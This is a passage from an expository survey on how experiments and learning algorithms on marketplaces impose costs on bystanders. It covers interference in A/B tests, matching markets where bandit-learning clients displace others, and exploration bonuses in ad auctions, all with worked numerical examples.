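Here p is the share of the catalogue that stays available, and α is lower when a few posts suit a viewer much better than the rest. They estimate α at 14.9 for viewing time, which means that keeping the loss to 5% takes 47% of all creators and viewers in each group, so a single test with two groups would use nearly the whole platform. For completed views α is 9.2 and each group would need 62%, which is impossible with two groups. The formula doesn't depend on the platform's size, so it implies that growth would not help, though their data can't rule out a slow improvement. It also underestimates the loss for very small groups, such as the 2% cell, where it predicts a 21.3% loss of viewing time. They advise operators to run a trial without any treatment first and to choose another design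 if isolating the groups reduces viewing too much. If a change works through a shared budget, for example, the platform can divide each advertiser's budget between the two groups and keep the full catalogue available to both.

### Clusters and time periods

A cluster design groups participants who compete with each other and gives the whole group the same treatment. Holtz and colleagues tested how much this helps in an experiment on 2.6 million Airbnb listings from 16 to 21 March 2019. They built clusters of up to 1,000 listings that guests tended to view in the same session. They assigned higher or lower guest fees to each listing separately in a random quarter of the clusters, and to whole clusters in the rest. The higher fees reduced bookings by an estimated 0.345 per listing under separate assignment and 0.277 under cluster assignment. Interference therefore accounted for at least 19.76%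 of the first estimate, and possibly more, because guests still compare listings in different clusters.

Holtz and colleagues think guests who saw a mixture of fees moved to the cheaper listings. Hosts reacting to each other probably contributed little to the interference, since only 21.3% had looked at another listing in their area in the month before the test. Pricing agents can check their rivals all day, so a market full of them may have a second source of interference that Airbnb mostly lacked in 2019.

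The experiment was not designed to measure losses relative to the existing policy. Airbnb raised fees for one group and lowered them for the other, so neither group kept the old fees. Newer listings kept the old fees, so they are the natural place to look for effects on bystanders.

Clustering reduces statistical precision, because the test compares thousands of clusters instead of millions of listings. It also doesn't fully separate the groups. At LinkedIn, a typical test gives some viewers a new feed and measures the effect on the creators they watch, so all of a creator's viewers should be in the same group. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, measure leakage as the share of a creator's interactions that involve viewers from the opposite group. An older method left it at 30%. Dropping every creator with more than 20% leakage removed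 about 85% of creators but lowered overall leakage only to 28.7%, because the dropped creators' viewers still watched others. Su and Yan instead remove the creators with the most leakage in steps and reassign their viewers each time, which brings leakage below 10%. The remaining creators are not typical, so the results need reweighting before they apply to all creators. This design is a good choice for measuring how a change that affects buyers also affects sellers.

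A switchback test switches the whole market between the old and new versions by hour or by day. The hotel town would sell 100 rooms on nights with the offer and 100 on nights without it, so the estimate would again be correct. The operator can also see how sellers' incomes differ between the two kinds of night. But since every guest gets the offer on the same nights, the test can't show what happens to guests who don't get it when others do. Switchbacks suit markets that clear quickly, such as ride-hailing. Airbnb guests often return over days or weeks before they book, so an offer on Monday can change a booking on Thursday, when the old version is running.

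### Testing algorithms that learn

A learning agent changes during the test, and on many platforms the treated and untreated versions learn from the same pool of data. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) show in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that sharing data can make the worse algorithm look better in the test.

Suppose an app seller assigns half its shoppers to an epsilon-greedy agent and half to an agent that only exploits. If the agents share data, the first agent's trials keep the second from getting stuck on the wrong price, but only the first agent's results suffer from them. Li and colleagues prove that the second agent's regret then stays below a constant, whereas on its own it would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The second agent therefore wins the test, but if the seller then uses it for everyone, the trials it relied on stop.

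When the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the comparison still identifies the better one in the cases Li and colleagues study. They suggest checking the comparison by gradually increasing the apparent winner's share of traffic. If overall results get worse as that share rises, the comparison is probably wrong.

The same problem affects any attempt to measure the cost of exploration by comparing an agent with a copy that only exploits. If both learn from the same data, the copy benefits from the agent's trials without running any itself, so the comparison overstates the cost of exploration. Giving each its own data removes this error, but each then has less to learn from and may need more trials on real customers.

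### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who has to judge whether a test harmed bystanders needs more than the difference between the groups. The operator should be able to supply:

- Results for untreated participants on both sides of the market, before and during the test.
- Results from at least two treated shares, such as 10% and 50%, or from both separate and cluster assignment as at Airbnb. If untreated participants do worse as the treated share grows, interference is the likely reason.
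- The leakage rate, if the test used clusters, or the result of a run with no treatment, if it split the market.
- Losses for individual participants as well as the average. Among 100 equal sellers, an average loss of 1% could mean that one of them lost everything.
- The smallest spillover that the test could have detected. A test with few clusters can miss a large loss and report no significant effect.
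- A record of which data each algorithm learned from.

These measurements become much harder to interpret when every agent in the market is learning at once. Results from before the test are a fair baseline only if the market is stable. If rivals' agents keep changing their prices, a seller's bad week may be due to the test, a rival's own trial or a rival's reaction to the test. Randomising one agent shows its effect given what the others were doing at the time, and that effect may be different a month later.

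No experiment can settle how to divide a joint loss among the agents that caused it. Suppose two shops normally charge $10 for the same item, and their agents both try $15 on the same day. A shopper who needs the item loses $5. If either agent had stayed at $10, the shopper would have bought there and lost nothing, so each agent's separate effect is $5, and the two effects add up to twice the actual loss. A platform that runs all the agents in its marketplace could freeze them at their baseline policies in randomly chosen cities and compare those cities with the rest. This would give the total cost of their learning in those markets, but not each agent's share of it, and the agents of firms outside the platform would keep learning throughout.

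## Matching platforms, where one agent's learning delays another's match

An agent on a matching platform can try a partner only by making that partner unavailable to everyone else for a while. This harms people who wanted the same partner, as well as the people they displace in turn. Because platforms make matches by explicit rules, theorists can trace the harm from one participant to the next, which is rarely possible in a live experiment.

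Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are clients who each hire one of three freelancers, X, Y and Z, every week. Their preferences come from an example by Liu and colleagues, with names added:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | X | Z |
| Cleo | Z | X | Y |
| X | Ben | Cleo | Ada |
| Y | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
| Z | Cleo | Ada | Ben |

The standard way to find a stable matching is a procedure that Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Every client asks for their first choice. A freelancer with several requests provisionally keeps the client they like best and rejects the rest. Each rejected client then asks the next freelancer on their list. The matches become final after a step with no rejections. Here each client asks for a different freelancer, so Ada gets X, Ben gets Y and Cleo gets Z.

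The procedure gives each member of the asking side the best partner they could have in any stable matching, and each member of the other side the worst. If the freelancers did the asking, X would get Ben, Y would get Ada and Z would get Cleo. That matching is stable too, because every freelancer has their first choice and no reason to leave, but Ada and Ben now have their second choices.

In Liu and colleagues' model, only the clients have to learn their preferences. The freelancers already know theirs, for instance from the pay on offer. A client's regret is how much worse they do than they would with their best stable partner.

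### Explore-then-commit, where everyone waits for the closest call

Under explore-then-commit, the platform rotates the clients through the freelancers until each client has tried each freelancer h times. It then runs the Gale-Shapley procedure once, on the clients' estimated rankings, and keeps the result. Liu and colleagues set the number of trials at

    h = (4/Δ²) × ln(1 + nΔ²N/4)

where n is the number of rounds and N the number of clients. Δ is the smallest gap, for any client in the market, between the value of their best stable partner and that of a worse one. With two clients, two freelancers, 10,000 rounds and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives:

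| Smallest gap of any client | Trials per freelancer | Trial rounds in all | Trial loss of a client whose own gap is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 114 | 228 | 57 |
| 0.05 | 4,164 | about 8,330 | about 2,080 |

The client in the last column is equally easy to please in both rows, but loses 36 times as much in the second row because another client can hardly tell two freelancers apart.

The platform can't just let that client stop early. Suppose both freelancers rank a senior client above a junior one. The senior client prefers the first freelancer by 0.05, and the junior client prefers the second by 0.5. If the senior client gets the ranking wrong and takes the second freelancer, the junior client loses 0.5 in every remaining round. The formula is conservative because it comes from an upper bound. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 1,150 trials per freelancer would minimise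 the junior client's expected loss, but that loss would still be about 1,020. Liu and colleagues show that the junior client's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds when the senior client's gap is at most 1/√n (0.01 here).

Most of this waiting prevents only small losses. The senior client loses 0.05 a round from a wrong choice, a tenth of what the junior client loses. A platform that broke near-ties in favour of the client with the stronger preference could end the trials much sooner. Stability doesn't allow this, because it depends only on the order of each client's preferences, not their strength.

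The platform also has to know Δ before it starts, which it can't. In this model it never sees the clients' results, so it can't adjust the length of the trials as it goes. The rotation does help some clients, such as one whom every freelancer ranks last. That client gets turns with freelancers they would otherwise never work with, so their regret can be negative.

### UCB, where a client's mistake can cost only other people

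Liu and colleagues also study a version without a separate trial phase. In every round, each client's agent ranks the freelancers by upper confidence bound, and the platform runs the Gale-Shapley algorithm on those rankings. Nobody needs to know Δ, and a client who already has good information doesn't have to repeat trials.

Now suppose Cleo's agent wrongly ranks X above Z, while Ada's and Ben's agents rank everyone correctly. The procedure then runs as follows:

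1. Ada and Cleo ask for X, and Ben asks for Y. X prefers Cleo and rejects Ada.
2. Ada asks for Y, who prefers her to Ben and rejects Ben.
3. Ben asks for X, who prefers him to Cleo and rejects Cleo.
4. Cleo asks for Z, who accepts.

Cleo ends up with Z, her true first choice, and loses nothing. Ada and Ben have swapped freelancers, so each gets their second choice. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, the gap between first and second choices is 1 for both Ada and Ben, so each loses 1 in every round this happens.

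The mistake doesn't correct itself, because Cleo's agent never gets X and so collects no new evidence about it. The agent's bonus for uncertainty about X rises slowly with time, while its bonus for Z falls with every job that Z does. Cleo's agent can therefore ask for X even when its own records show that Z has done better work. As long as the other two submit their true rankings, the same four steps repeat in every round, and Ada's and Ben's losses grow without limit.

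The usual checks would not reveal this. Cleo's results are perfect. The matching is stable, since it is the one that would result if the freelancers did the asking, and X and Y are better off than before. UCB guarantees that each client's regret, measured against their worst stable partner, grows only logarithmically with time. Ada and Ben already have those partners, so they lose nothing by that measure.

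How much one client's learning affects others depends on the preferences on both sides. If the clients and freelancers form pairs who are each other's first choice, the bound on each client's regret is the same as for a lone learner. If all the clients rank the freelancers the same way and all the freelancers rank the clients the same way, the losses fall mainly on clients in the middle and lower part of the ranking. With 20 on each side and equal gaps, the main term of the bound is largest for the 14th client, at nearly ten times the first client's. The 20th client can only gain, because any mistake by higher-ranked clients gives them someone better than their stable partner.

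### The timetable decides who pays

A platform that controls the trials can choose which clients they make worse off. *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that fills every place in every round and serves clients in a known order, such as seniority. In its example, three clients each have a different favourite, so they would not conflict if the platform knew their preferences. But the first client likes the second client's favourite almost as much as their own, and the second likes the third client's favourite almost as much as their own, so the platform needs many trials to learn which option each of them prefers. The third client takes whoever is left, so the platform does not need to learn that client's preferences.

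It can run the two long trials together or one after the other. As the number of rounds grows, each client's loss approaches one of these figures multiplied by the logarithm of that number:

| | First client | Second client | Third client | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long trials together | 22 | 20 | 202 | 244 |
| Long trials one after the other | 22 | 222 | 2.02 | 246.02 |

When the trials run together, the first client tries the second client's favourite freelancer while the second tries the third client's favourite, which leaves the third with the freelancer they like least. When the trials run separately, the third client almost always has a good match, but the second is matched with their least favourite freelancer during the first client's trial. A platform that minimised the total loss would put 83% of it on the one client it doesn't need to learn about, and avoiding that would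 raise the total by less than 1%. The platform could also mix the two timetables so that the second and third clients each lose about 111.

If a platform never makes this choice, its clients still share the loss in some proportion. In a simulation of ten million rounds, a standard UCB-type rule put about 80% of the loss on the third client. The exact figures in the table are limits for very long runs, and losses in the simulations were well above them.

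No exploration schedule can prevent all the losses that clients' learning imposes on others. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of market, cites a lower bound on regret of order N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ, for N clients, K freelancers and T rounds. A client learning alone would face roughly the second term. The first term grows with the number of clients and is much larger than the second when the gap Δ is small.

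### Payments between partners

Without payments, a platform that keeps the matching stable in every round can't guarantee every client low regret against their best stable partner, as Ada and Ben found. *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners* (Cen and Shah, 2022) shows that the platform can guarantee this if matched partners pay each other under a suitable rule, in a model where both sides learn.

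Their main rule is the balanced transfer, under which the partner who values the match more pays half the difference to the other. If a client values a match at 10 and the freelancer values it at 4, the client pays 3 and both end up with 7. Both partners then value their match equally, so the pair with the highest value in the market are each other's first choice. Once that pair is set aside, the same reasoning applies to everyone else, so there is only one stable matching, rather than the two that caused Ada and Ben to lose out.

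Cen and Shah prove that the matching is then stable in every round, that everyone's regret grows only with the logarithm of time, and that the participants' total value is at least half the maximum. The result requires that:

- everyone reports their upper confidence bounds honestly and starts with at least one observation of every possible partner
- everyone would rather have a partner than none
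- no two possible pairs have exactly the same total value, though this condition can be relaxed
- the platform can set a different payment for each pair.

Where the last condition fails, Cen and Shah prove that some rule setting a single price per provider can also give stability and low regret for everyone, provided that the values users place on providers have an upper limit. They give no guarantee about total value. Charging participants in proportion to their own interest in a match, as a platform might charge advertisers, doesn't help. If the charge takes the whole value of every match, no one gains by leaving for another partner, so any matching the platform imposes counts as stable.

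A rule is "unfair" here only if some participants' losses grow with the logarithm of time while others' grow faster. One client could therefore lose 100 times as much as another under a "fair" rule. The bound also still depends on the smallest gap in the market, so one slow learner can delay the others.

Low regret also doesn't mean that a client is well off. Suppose that first, second and third choices are worth 3, 2 and 1 to Ada, Ben and Cleo, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to the freelancers. With balanced transfers, every client gets their first choice, but Ada pays X 1.45 and keeps 1.55. She had 2 when Cleo's mistake went uncorrected and there were no transfers. Her regret is low under the payment rule only because Cen and Shah measure it against the stable matching with payments included. If the freelancers' values were 4, 2 and 1 instead, the swapped matching would be the stable one, and Y would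 pay Ada 1, exactly making up for her loss of X.

### The subsidy that would keep people from leaving

A platform that is still learning will sometimes propose matches that people would rather abandon. Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback*, measure how far such a proposal is from being stable. In their model the platform chooses both the matches and the payments. For any group of participants, they take the most that the group could get by matching among themselves and subtract what it gets now:

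    Subset Instability = the largest value, over all groups S, of
                         (the most S could get on its own) − (what S gets now)

They prove that this equals the smallest total subsidy that would leave no person or pair with a reason to go elsewhere. It is zero only if the outcome is already stable.

In their example, Charlene needs a service that Percy or Quinn could provide. Percy's work is worth 9 to her and costs him 5, while Quinn's is worth 12 to her and costs Quinn 10. Hiring Percy therefore creates a value of 4, while hiring Quinn creates only 2. The stable outcome is that Charlene hires Percy at any price between 5 and 7. Suppose the platform doesn't know these figures exactly, overestimates the value of hiring Quinn, and matches Charlene with Quinn at a price of 11. Charlene and Quinn then gain 1 each, and Percy gains nothing.

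Charlene and Percy now have 1 between them and could have 4, so the Subset Instability is 3. A subsidy of 2 for Charlene and 1 for Percy would keep them from leaving, and would give them what they would have had if she had hired Percy at a price of 6. The market as a whole loses only 2 because Quinn gains 1, but the platform can't take that gain back, so the subsidy has to be larger than the loss. The measure includes Percy even though he took no part in the trial. The subsidy is a payment to keep people on the platform, which may differ from what they should receive for being experimented on.

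Jagadeesan and colleagues then ask how much instability builds up while the platform learns. Their algorithm sets matches and payments as if every value were at the top of its confidence range. The bounds below leave out logarithmic factors. N is the number of participants, at most n of whom are present in any round, and T is the number of rounds. The last column assumes that everyone is present in every round.

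| What the platform assumes about preferences | Bound on total instability | Bound per participant if the market is four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | N√(nT) | Doubles |
| Everyone belongs to one of C known types with the same preferences | C√(nT) | Halves |
| Preferences depend on d known features of the partner | d√N × √(nT) | Stays the same |

The first bound can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors, so a large platform that treats everyone as unique will incur large losses while it learns. A platform that sorts people into types can apply what it learns from a few people to others of the same type. The table doesn't include losses from sorting people into the wrong types.

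Jagadeesan and colleagues also use a test of stability that is harder to pass than Cen and Shah's. Cen and Shah assume that a pair who leave the platform would keep using its payment rule, whereas Jagadeesan and colleagues let the pair agree on any price. A platform whose users can easily make private deals should use the harder test.

### What newer algorithms change

Ada and Ben can also be protected without money. In *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (Kong and Li, 2023), clients explore before asking for freelancers under the Gale-Shapley procedure. Each client's regret against their best stable partner is then of order K log T/Δ². The method doesn't require a central platform or advance knowledge of Δ. The junior client's problem remains, because Δ is still the smallest relevant gap of any client. If that gap is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the bound is 100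 times larger for everyone.

The closest calls often don't affect the matching, so the platform can leave them unsettled. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies markets where neither side knows its preferences at the start. Its method stops the trials as soon as the rankings known so far determine the best stable matching for one side. In a market of two clients and two freelancers, for example, one client and one freelancer may clearly prefer each other. The other two will then be matched whatever they prefer, so the platform doesn't need to learn their close preferences. If the clear preferences have gaps of 0.5 and the others 0.05, settling only the clear ones takes about a hundredth of the trials needed to settle them all. In simulations with up to 20 participants on each side, stopping early and dropping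 settled pairs from the trials each reduced the number of matches needed. The method can't help the junior client, however, because in that case the matching depends on the senior client's close call.

Interviews let participants learn without taking a partner away for a whole round. In *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews*, Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues (2026) have each job seeker interview with two employers per round, the one they will apply to and one from a rota. With a central coordinator, total regret stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Employers may also be unsure of their preferences and turn down a good candidate by mistake. Without a coordinator, an employer who has done this can leave the post empty for a round to signal that the candidate may try again, but the applicant they turn away that round goes unmatched.

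Regret in this model excludes the time spent on interviews, which never stop. With 20 job seekers and 10,000 rounds, the rota alone produces 200,000 interviews. If each took up employer time worth 0.01, on a scale where the best possible match is worth 1, employers would lose 2,000 in total, and this loss would keep growing while the model's regret stayed flat. Cheap quotes from plumbers raised the same problem. A regret bound that doesn't depend on time can also be too large to be useful in practice. For general markets without coordination, the bound contains a factor of more than 10²¹ even with two job seekers and two employers.

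### Assumptions that real platforms break

The number of repetitions is the hardest assumption to meet. At one job a week, the 228 trial rounds in the first example would take more than four years, and the 8,330 rounds in the second would take 160 years. Few clients of a freelance platform could learn this way from their own experience, so the platform has to pool data across similar clients. Its mistakes about who is similar affect people who had no say in the grouping.

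Software can complete thousands of rounds quickly. *Islands of Stability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies matching to services that send users' queries to different language models. Its method needs only comparisons, such as which of two language models gave the better answer. It also allows participants to come and go, while most other matching models assume a fixed set.

Studies of matching platforms also tend to assume fixed preferences. In *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (Lin, Mauras and colleagues, 2026), the value of a job depends on features such as its budget and deadline, which change from round to round. A small change that hardly matters to one worker can then rearrange the stable matching and cause large losses for others. When the features vary at random, the paper shows that worst-case regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). This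 is the same rate as for a lone learner using explore-then-commit, and much faster than logarithmic growth.

Another weakness is the reliance on honest reports. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is only one stable matching and everyone else reports their upper confidence bounds, a client can't gain much by submitting a false ranking. They leave open what a client could gain when there are several stable matchings. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that feedback is honest. A trial phase also requires people to accept partners they don't want, but in practice many would refuse or leave.

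A chain of rejections like the one Cleo set off requires almost none of these assumptions, because one mistaken request in a single run of the procedure can change two other clients' matches. An operator that collects everyone's rankings can look for such chains by changing one client's ranking, rerunning the procedure and checking whose matches change. If Cleo's agent had ranked Z first, Cleo would have had the same match, but Ada and Ben would both have had their first choices.

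## Auctions, where bids and rankings are used to learn

Advertising platforms, like matching platforms, have a limited number of places to allocate, but their rankings also set prices. An advertiser can therefore keep its place and still pay more because of someone else's trial.

A search engine that receives the query "plumber" has a few ad slots to fill, and it usually charges an advertiser only when someone clicks. An ad's click-through rate, or click rate for short, is the share of displays that lead to a click, and it is higher in better slots. The engine multiplies each bid by the ad's estimated click rate and fills the slots from the highest result down. Each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its slot:

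    price per click = (next ad's bid × next ad's estimated click rate)
                      ÷ own estimated click rate

If two advertisers both bid $1 and have estimated click rates of 0.10 and 0.08, the first gets the better slot and pays $0.80 per click.

With a single slot and known click rates, an advertiser does best by bidding exactly what a click is worth to it. Li, Mahdian and McAfee show in *Value of Learning in Sponsored Search Auctions* that if the platform never explores, the owner of a new ad has a reason to bid more than this. Each extra display adds to a record that is useful in later auctions, so newcomers pay for the learning through their bids.

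### Swapping ads while prices stay fixed

Wortman, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2007), in *Maintaining Equilibria During Exploration in Sponsored Search Auctions*, propose a way to explore that gives advertisers no reason to change their bids. Their method, k-swap, works as follows:

1. The engine ranks the ads as usual and fixes each advertiser's price per click until the run ends.
2. For each search, it picks a distance k at random, from 1 up to the number of slots.
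3. It swaps ads that are k slots apart, each pair with a preset probability, and never moves an ad twice in one search. An ad without a slot can also take the k-th slot from the bottom.
4. After the run, it publishes the new click rates, and advertisers adjust their bids before the next run.

The swaps could tempt an advertiser in two ways. It might prefer a slot that the swaps harm less, or it might bid low, give up its slot and wait for the engine to show its ad as a trial, which the model treats as free. Wortman and colleagues therefore limit the swap probabilities so that, for every advertiser with a slot,

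    profit in own slot, with swaps ≥ profit in any other slot, with swaps
    profit in own slot, with swaps ≥ chance of a free display × click rate there
                                     × value of a click

Their example has two slots, with click rates of 1 and 0.5 for every ad, and three advertisers who value a click at $3, $3 and $1. The first two hold the slots and pay $2 and $1 per click, so each makes $1 per search. The third is a newcomer without a slot. Since the first advertiser would be just as happy in the second slot, the swaps have to reduce profit in both slots equally. They do so if the newcomer enters the second slot one and a half times as often as the top two ads trade places. Wortman and colleagues print 2/7 and 3/7 as the highest probabilities allowed, but their formulas give 4/11 for the top two ads and 6/11 for the newcomer. The results per search are:

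| | Without swaps | With swaps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First incumbent's profit | $1.00 | $0.82 | −2/11 |
| Second incumbent's profit | $1.00 | $0.82 | −2/11 |
| Newcomer's profit | $0 | $0.27 | +3/11 |
| Platform's revenue | $2.50 | $2.05 | −5/11 |
| Everyone together | $4.50 | $3.95 | −6/11 |

At this limit, an incumbent that gave up its slot would get a free display in 6 of every 11 searches and make $0.82 per search, the same as if it stayed. With any more exploration, it would make more by leaving.

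The condition keeps bids stable, but each incumbent still loses 18% of its profit and can't recover the loss by bidding differently. An operator therefore can't show that exploration was harmless by reporting that bids didn't change.

Exploring more slowly doesn't help much either. Each display of the newcomer costs the platform 83 cents and each incumbent 33 cents, whatever the swap rate. Halving the swap rate halves the loss per search but doubles the number of searches needed to learn the same amount. Under the bound that Wortman and colleagues use, about 27,400 displays of the newcomer are needed to be 95% sure that the estimates are within 0.01 of the true rates. Those displays would cost the platform about $22,800 and each incumbent about $9,100.

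Advertisers who know their click rates better than the engine may still gain by changing their bids. If the engine's estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, the gain in this example is at most 4 cents per search, and Wortman and colleagues suggest that a small fee for changing bids could offset it. The engine can explore less if an ad's click rate is its appeal multiplied by the slot's visibility. It then needs to learn only about ads without a slot, and can try them in the last slot. But whoever holds that slot then bears the incumbents' entire loss, as Plumber B did.

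*Exploration via design and the cost of uncertainty in keyword auctions* (Singh, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2007) replaces random swaps with a fixed rotation that gives each ad under test one turn in each of the top slots. Bids can settle at new levels. The paper also counts the effect on people who search, measured by how likely they are to click on the ads they see. That likelihood stays the same in the k-swap example because all three ads are equally appealing, but a search engine testing a poor ad would also waste its users' attention.

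### A bonus that makes advertisers pay

The platform bears the largest loss under k-swap because prices are fixed. Li, Mahdian and McAfee propose a rule that lets prices move and shifts the cost to advertisers. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each ad's click rate, much as UCB does:

    bonus = C × √(estimated click rate ÷ displays so far)
    score = bid × (estimated click rate + bonus)
    price per click = next ad's score ÷ (own estimated click rate + own bonus)

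Displays in less visible slots count for less, and the platform chooses C. Suppose an incumbent and a newcomer compete for one slot, and a click is worth $1 to each of them, which is also what they bid. The incumbent's click rate is 0.10 after 10,000 displays, and the newcomer's is 0.08 after 100. If these estimates are correct, the results are:

| Per 1,000 displays | No bonus | C = 0.5 | C = 1, at the start |
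|---|---|---|---|
| Ad in the slot | Incumbent | Incumbent | Newcomer |
| Price per click | $0.80 | $0.93 | $0.95 |
| Platform's revenue | $80.00 | $92.68 | $76.22 |
| Incumbent's profit | $20.00 | $7.32 | $0 |
| Newcomer's profit | $0 | $0 | $3.78 |

With C at 0.5, the ranking doesn't change, so the newcomer gets no extra displays and the platform learns nothing new about it. The bonus, though meant for exploration, still raises the price the incumbent pays, and the incumbent loses almost two thirds of its profit to the platform.

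With C at 1, the newcomer does get a trial. After about 50 displays, its bonus has shrunk enough for the incumbent to win the slot back. The newcomer's score is just below the incumbent's, so the incumbent pays nearly $1 per click, and the platform recovers its loss from the trial within about five displays. The incumbent keeps paying the higher price because a newcomer that isn't shown keeps its bonus. Over the incumbent's next 30,000 displays, the newcomer gets only about 20 more.

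Li, Mahdian and McAfee tested the rule in simulations based on searches at Yahoo. Revenue was consistently higher with the bonus than without it. The total value of clicks to advertisers rose in the early rounds with C at 2, but fell with C at 6. The researchers assumed that advertisers never change their bids.

A platform can measure this price effect without running an experiment. It has the bids and scores for every auction, so it can recalculate each price without the bonuses and record the difference as a cost of exploration. In the example, the difference is 13 cents per click. The calculation holds bids fixed, which is a weakness if advertisers bid less when prices rise.

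### Evidence from new ads in an app store

*Auctions Meet Bandits* uses records from an Android app store that sells one ad slot per search and charges the advertiser when a user installs the app. The store uses Thompson sampling, which starts each new ad with an assumed distribution of install rates, updates it after every display, and ranks ads by random draws from the current distributions. The starting distribution has an average of 0.1 for every new ad, but the median install rate was actually 0.0013.

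The study simulates other starting values for 1,800 keywords over one week. A starting value of 0.002 gives the greatest total value to advertisers and the platform together. A value of 0.1 raises the platform's revenue by about 32% but lowers total value by about 5%. Based on the study's rounded totals, advertisers as a group lose roughly a sixth of their surplus. About 60% of that loss goes to the platform, and nobody gets the rest. The extra revenue comes mostly from auctions in which a new ad finishes second and pushes up the winner's price, while revenue from auctions that new ads win falls.

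The effect is largest where one advertiser dominates a keyword. By choosing a separate starting value for each of these keywords, the store could almost triple its revenue from them while reducing total value by less than 1%. A regulator who looked only at total value would see almost no harm. The study suggests that regulators could regard such inflated starting values as an "abuse of the learning process".

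In the simulations, a UCB rule brought in about 25% more revenue than Thompson sampling, although both explored the same amount, giving new ads 18% of displays. Under UCB, ads that rarely win keep a bonus that inflates their scores, so winners pay more.

The study finds no sign that incumbents respond to a newcomer by bidding low for a while, letting it win and waiting for its score to drop. Even in simulations with very patient bidders, revenue at the highest starting value was only about 9% lower. A strong new bidder arrives about once every 70 auctions, so getting rid of one rival doesn't keep prices down for long.

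Soboleva and Pudovikov (2025), in *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that older ads can have a similar problem to new ones, since a few bad early results can stop a good ad from being shown. They adapt UCB to pay-per-click auctions with several positions and add a control that protects the platform's short-term profit. Such a control would not limit what incumbents pay. In the example with C at 0.5, the platform's profit rises from the first display.

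### How little exploration an auction may need

Hummel and McAfee (2016), in *Machine Learning in an Auction Environment*, find that deliberate exploration adds very little when competition varies from one auction to the next. A new ad that usually loses will sometimes face weak rivals and win on its current estimate, so the platform learns about it without giving up a better ad.

They also calculate how large a bonus should be to maximise total value. After k displays, the chance of ranking an ad wrongly because of a bad estimate is proportional to 1/√k, and so is the average loss when this happens. The expected loss is therefore proportional to 1/k, and one more display reduces it by an amount roughly proportional to 1/k². The right bonus shrinks as 1/k², while UCB's shrinks only as 1/√k. Between the first display and the hundredth, the right bonus falls by a factor of about 10,000 and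 UCB's by a factor of 10.

In the main simulations, the new ad's click rate was about 1%, and the platform's initial estimate was typically off by 20% or 30% of that. Adding the best bonus changed total value by between −0.016% and +0.021%, and no change was statistically significant. Even with an uncertainty of about 70% and much steadier competition, the gain was under 0.2%. In one of those settings, a UCB bonus reduced total value by 1.04% compared with no deliberate exploration.

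McAfee also co-wrote the Yahoo study, which found larger benefits. In that study, the same ads competed with the same bids in every round, so an ad that started badly never competed against weaker ones. Real platforms fall somewhere between the settings of the two papers. The app store results fit the later paper fairly well, since total value hardly changed for starting values up to 0.002 and fell above that.

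A platform that wants to justify an exploration bonus should therefore first count how often new ads win without one. If they win regularly, a large bonus probably increases revenue more than it helps learning. Deliberate trials are easier to justify for keywords with a dominant advertiser, where a newcomer might otherwise never appear. A bonus can also raise prices most for those keywords, so the platform could run the trials but leave the bonus out of the incumbent's price. That would change the payment rule, and bidders might respond.

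### What truthful bidding costs

An auction is truthful if no advertiser can gain by misstating how much it values a click. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies how much learning a platform must give up to guarantee truthfulness for every possible sequence of clicks.

Payments are hard to calculate because what an advertiser should pay depends on how many clicks it would have received with a lower bid. With a lower bid, the platform might have shown other ads, and it can't know whether anyone would have clicked on them. Babaioff and colleagues prove that, with two advertisers and no randomisation, the platform can avoid this problem only by ignoring bids in every round that affects later choices.

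The proposed auction therefore uses explore-then-commit and ignores bids until the trial phase ends. Clicks in that phase are free because bids don't affect who gets them. The best advertiser loses displays during the trials but doesn't pay a price inflated by a bonus.

Regret here is the lost value of clicks to advertisers, before subtracting what they pay the platform. In the worst case it grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, which is usual for explore-then-commit; the best bandit algorithms achieve √T. For more than two advertisers, the proof needs an extra assumption about how one advertiser's bid affects the others. Devanur and Kakade found the same T^(2/3) rate for the platform's lost revenue. *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010) finds that with several slots regret can be of order T, which means that the average loss per search need not shrink.

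Later work by Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins closes the gap with randomised auctions in which honest bidding is best on average, but payments vary enormously. An advertiser with a small budget might reasonably prefer slower learning to a fair but unpredictable bill.

### Bidders that explore

Bidders can also run trials, and some of the clearest evidence comes from financial markets. In *Exploratory Trading*, Clark-Joseph (2012) studied account-level records for a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Some orders in such a market wait in a public order book until someone accepts their price, while others, called aggressive orders, trade immediately against a waiting order. Of 30 high-frequency traders, eight made money overall on their aggressive orders, and all eight consistently lost money on their smallest aggressive orders.

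Clark-Joseph explains the small orders as a way to buy information. These traders can easily predict whether other people are about to buy or sell, but not whether the price will move, because that depends on how quickly new resting orders replace those already taken. A small order lets a trader see what happens to the order book before risking a large one.

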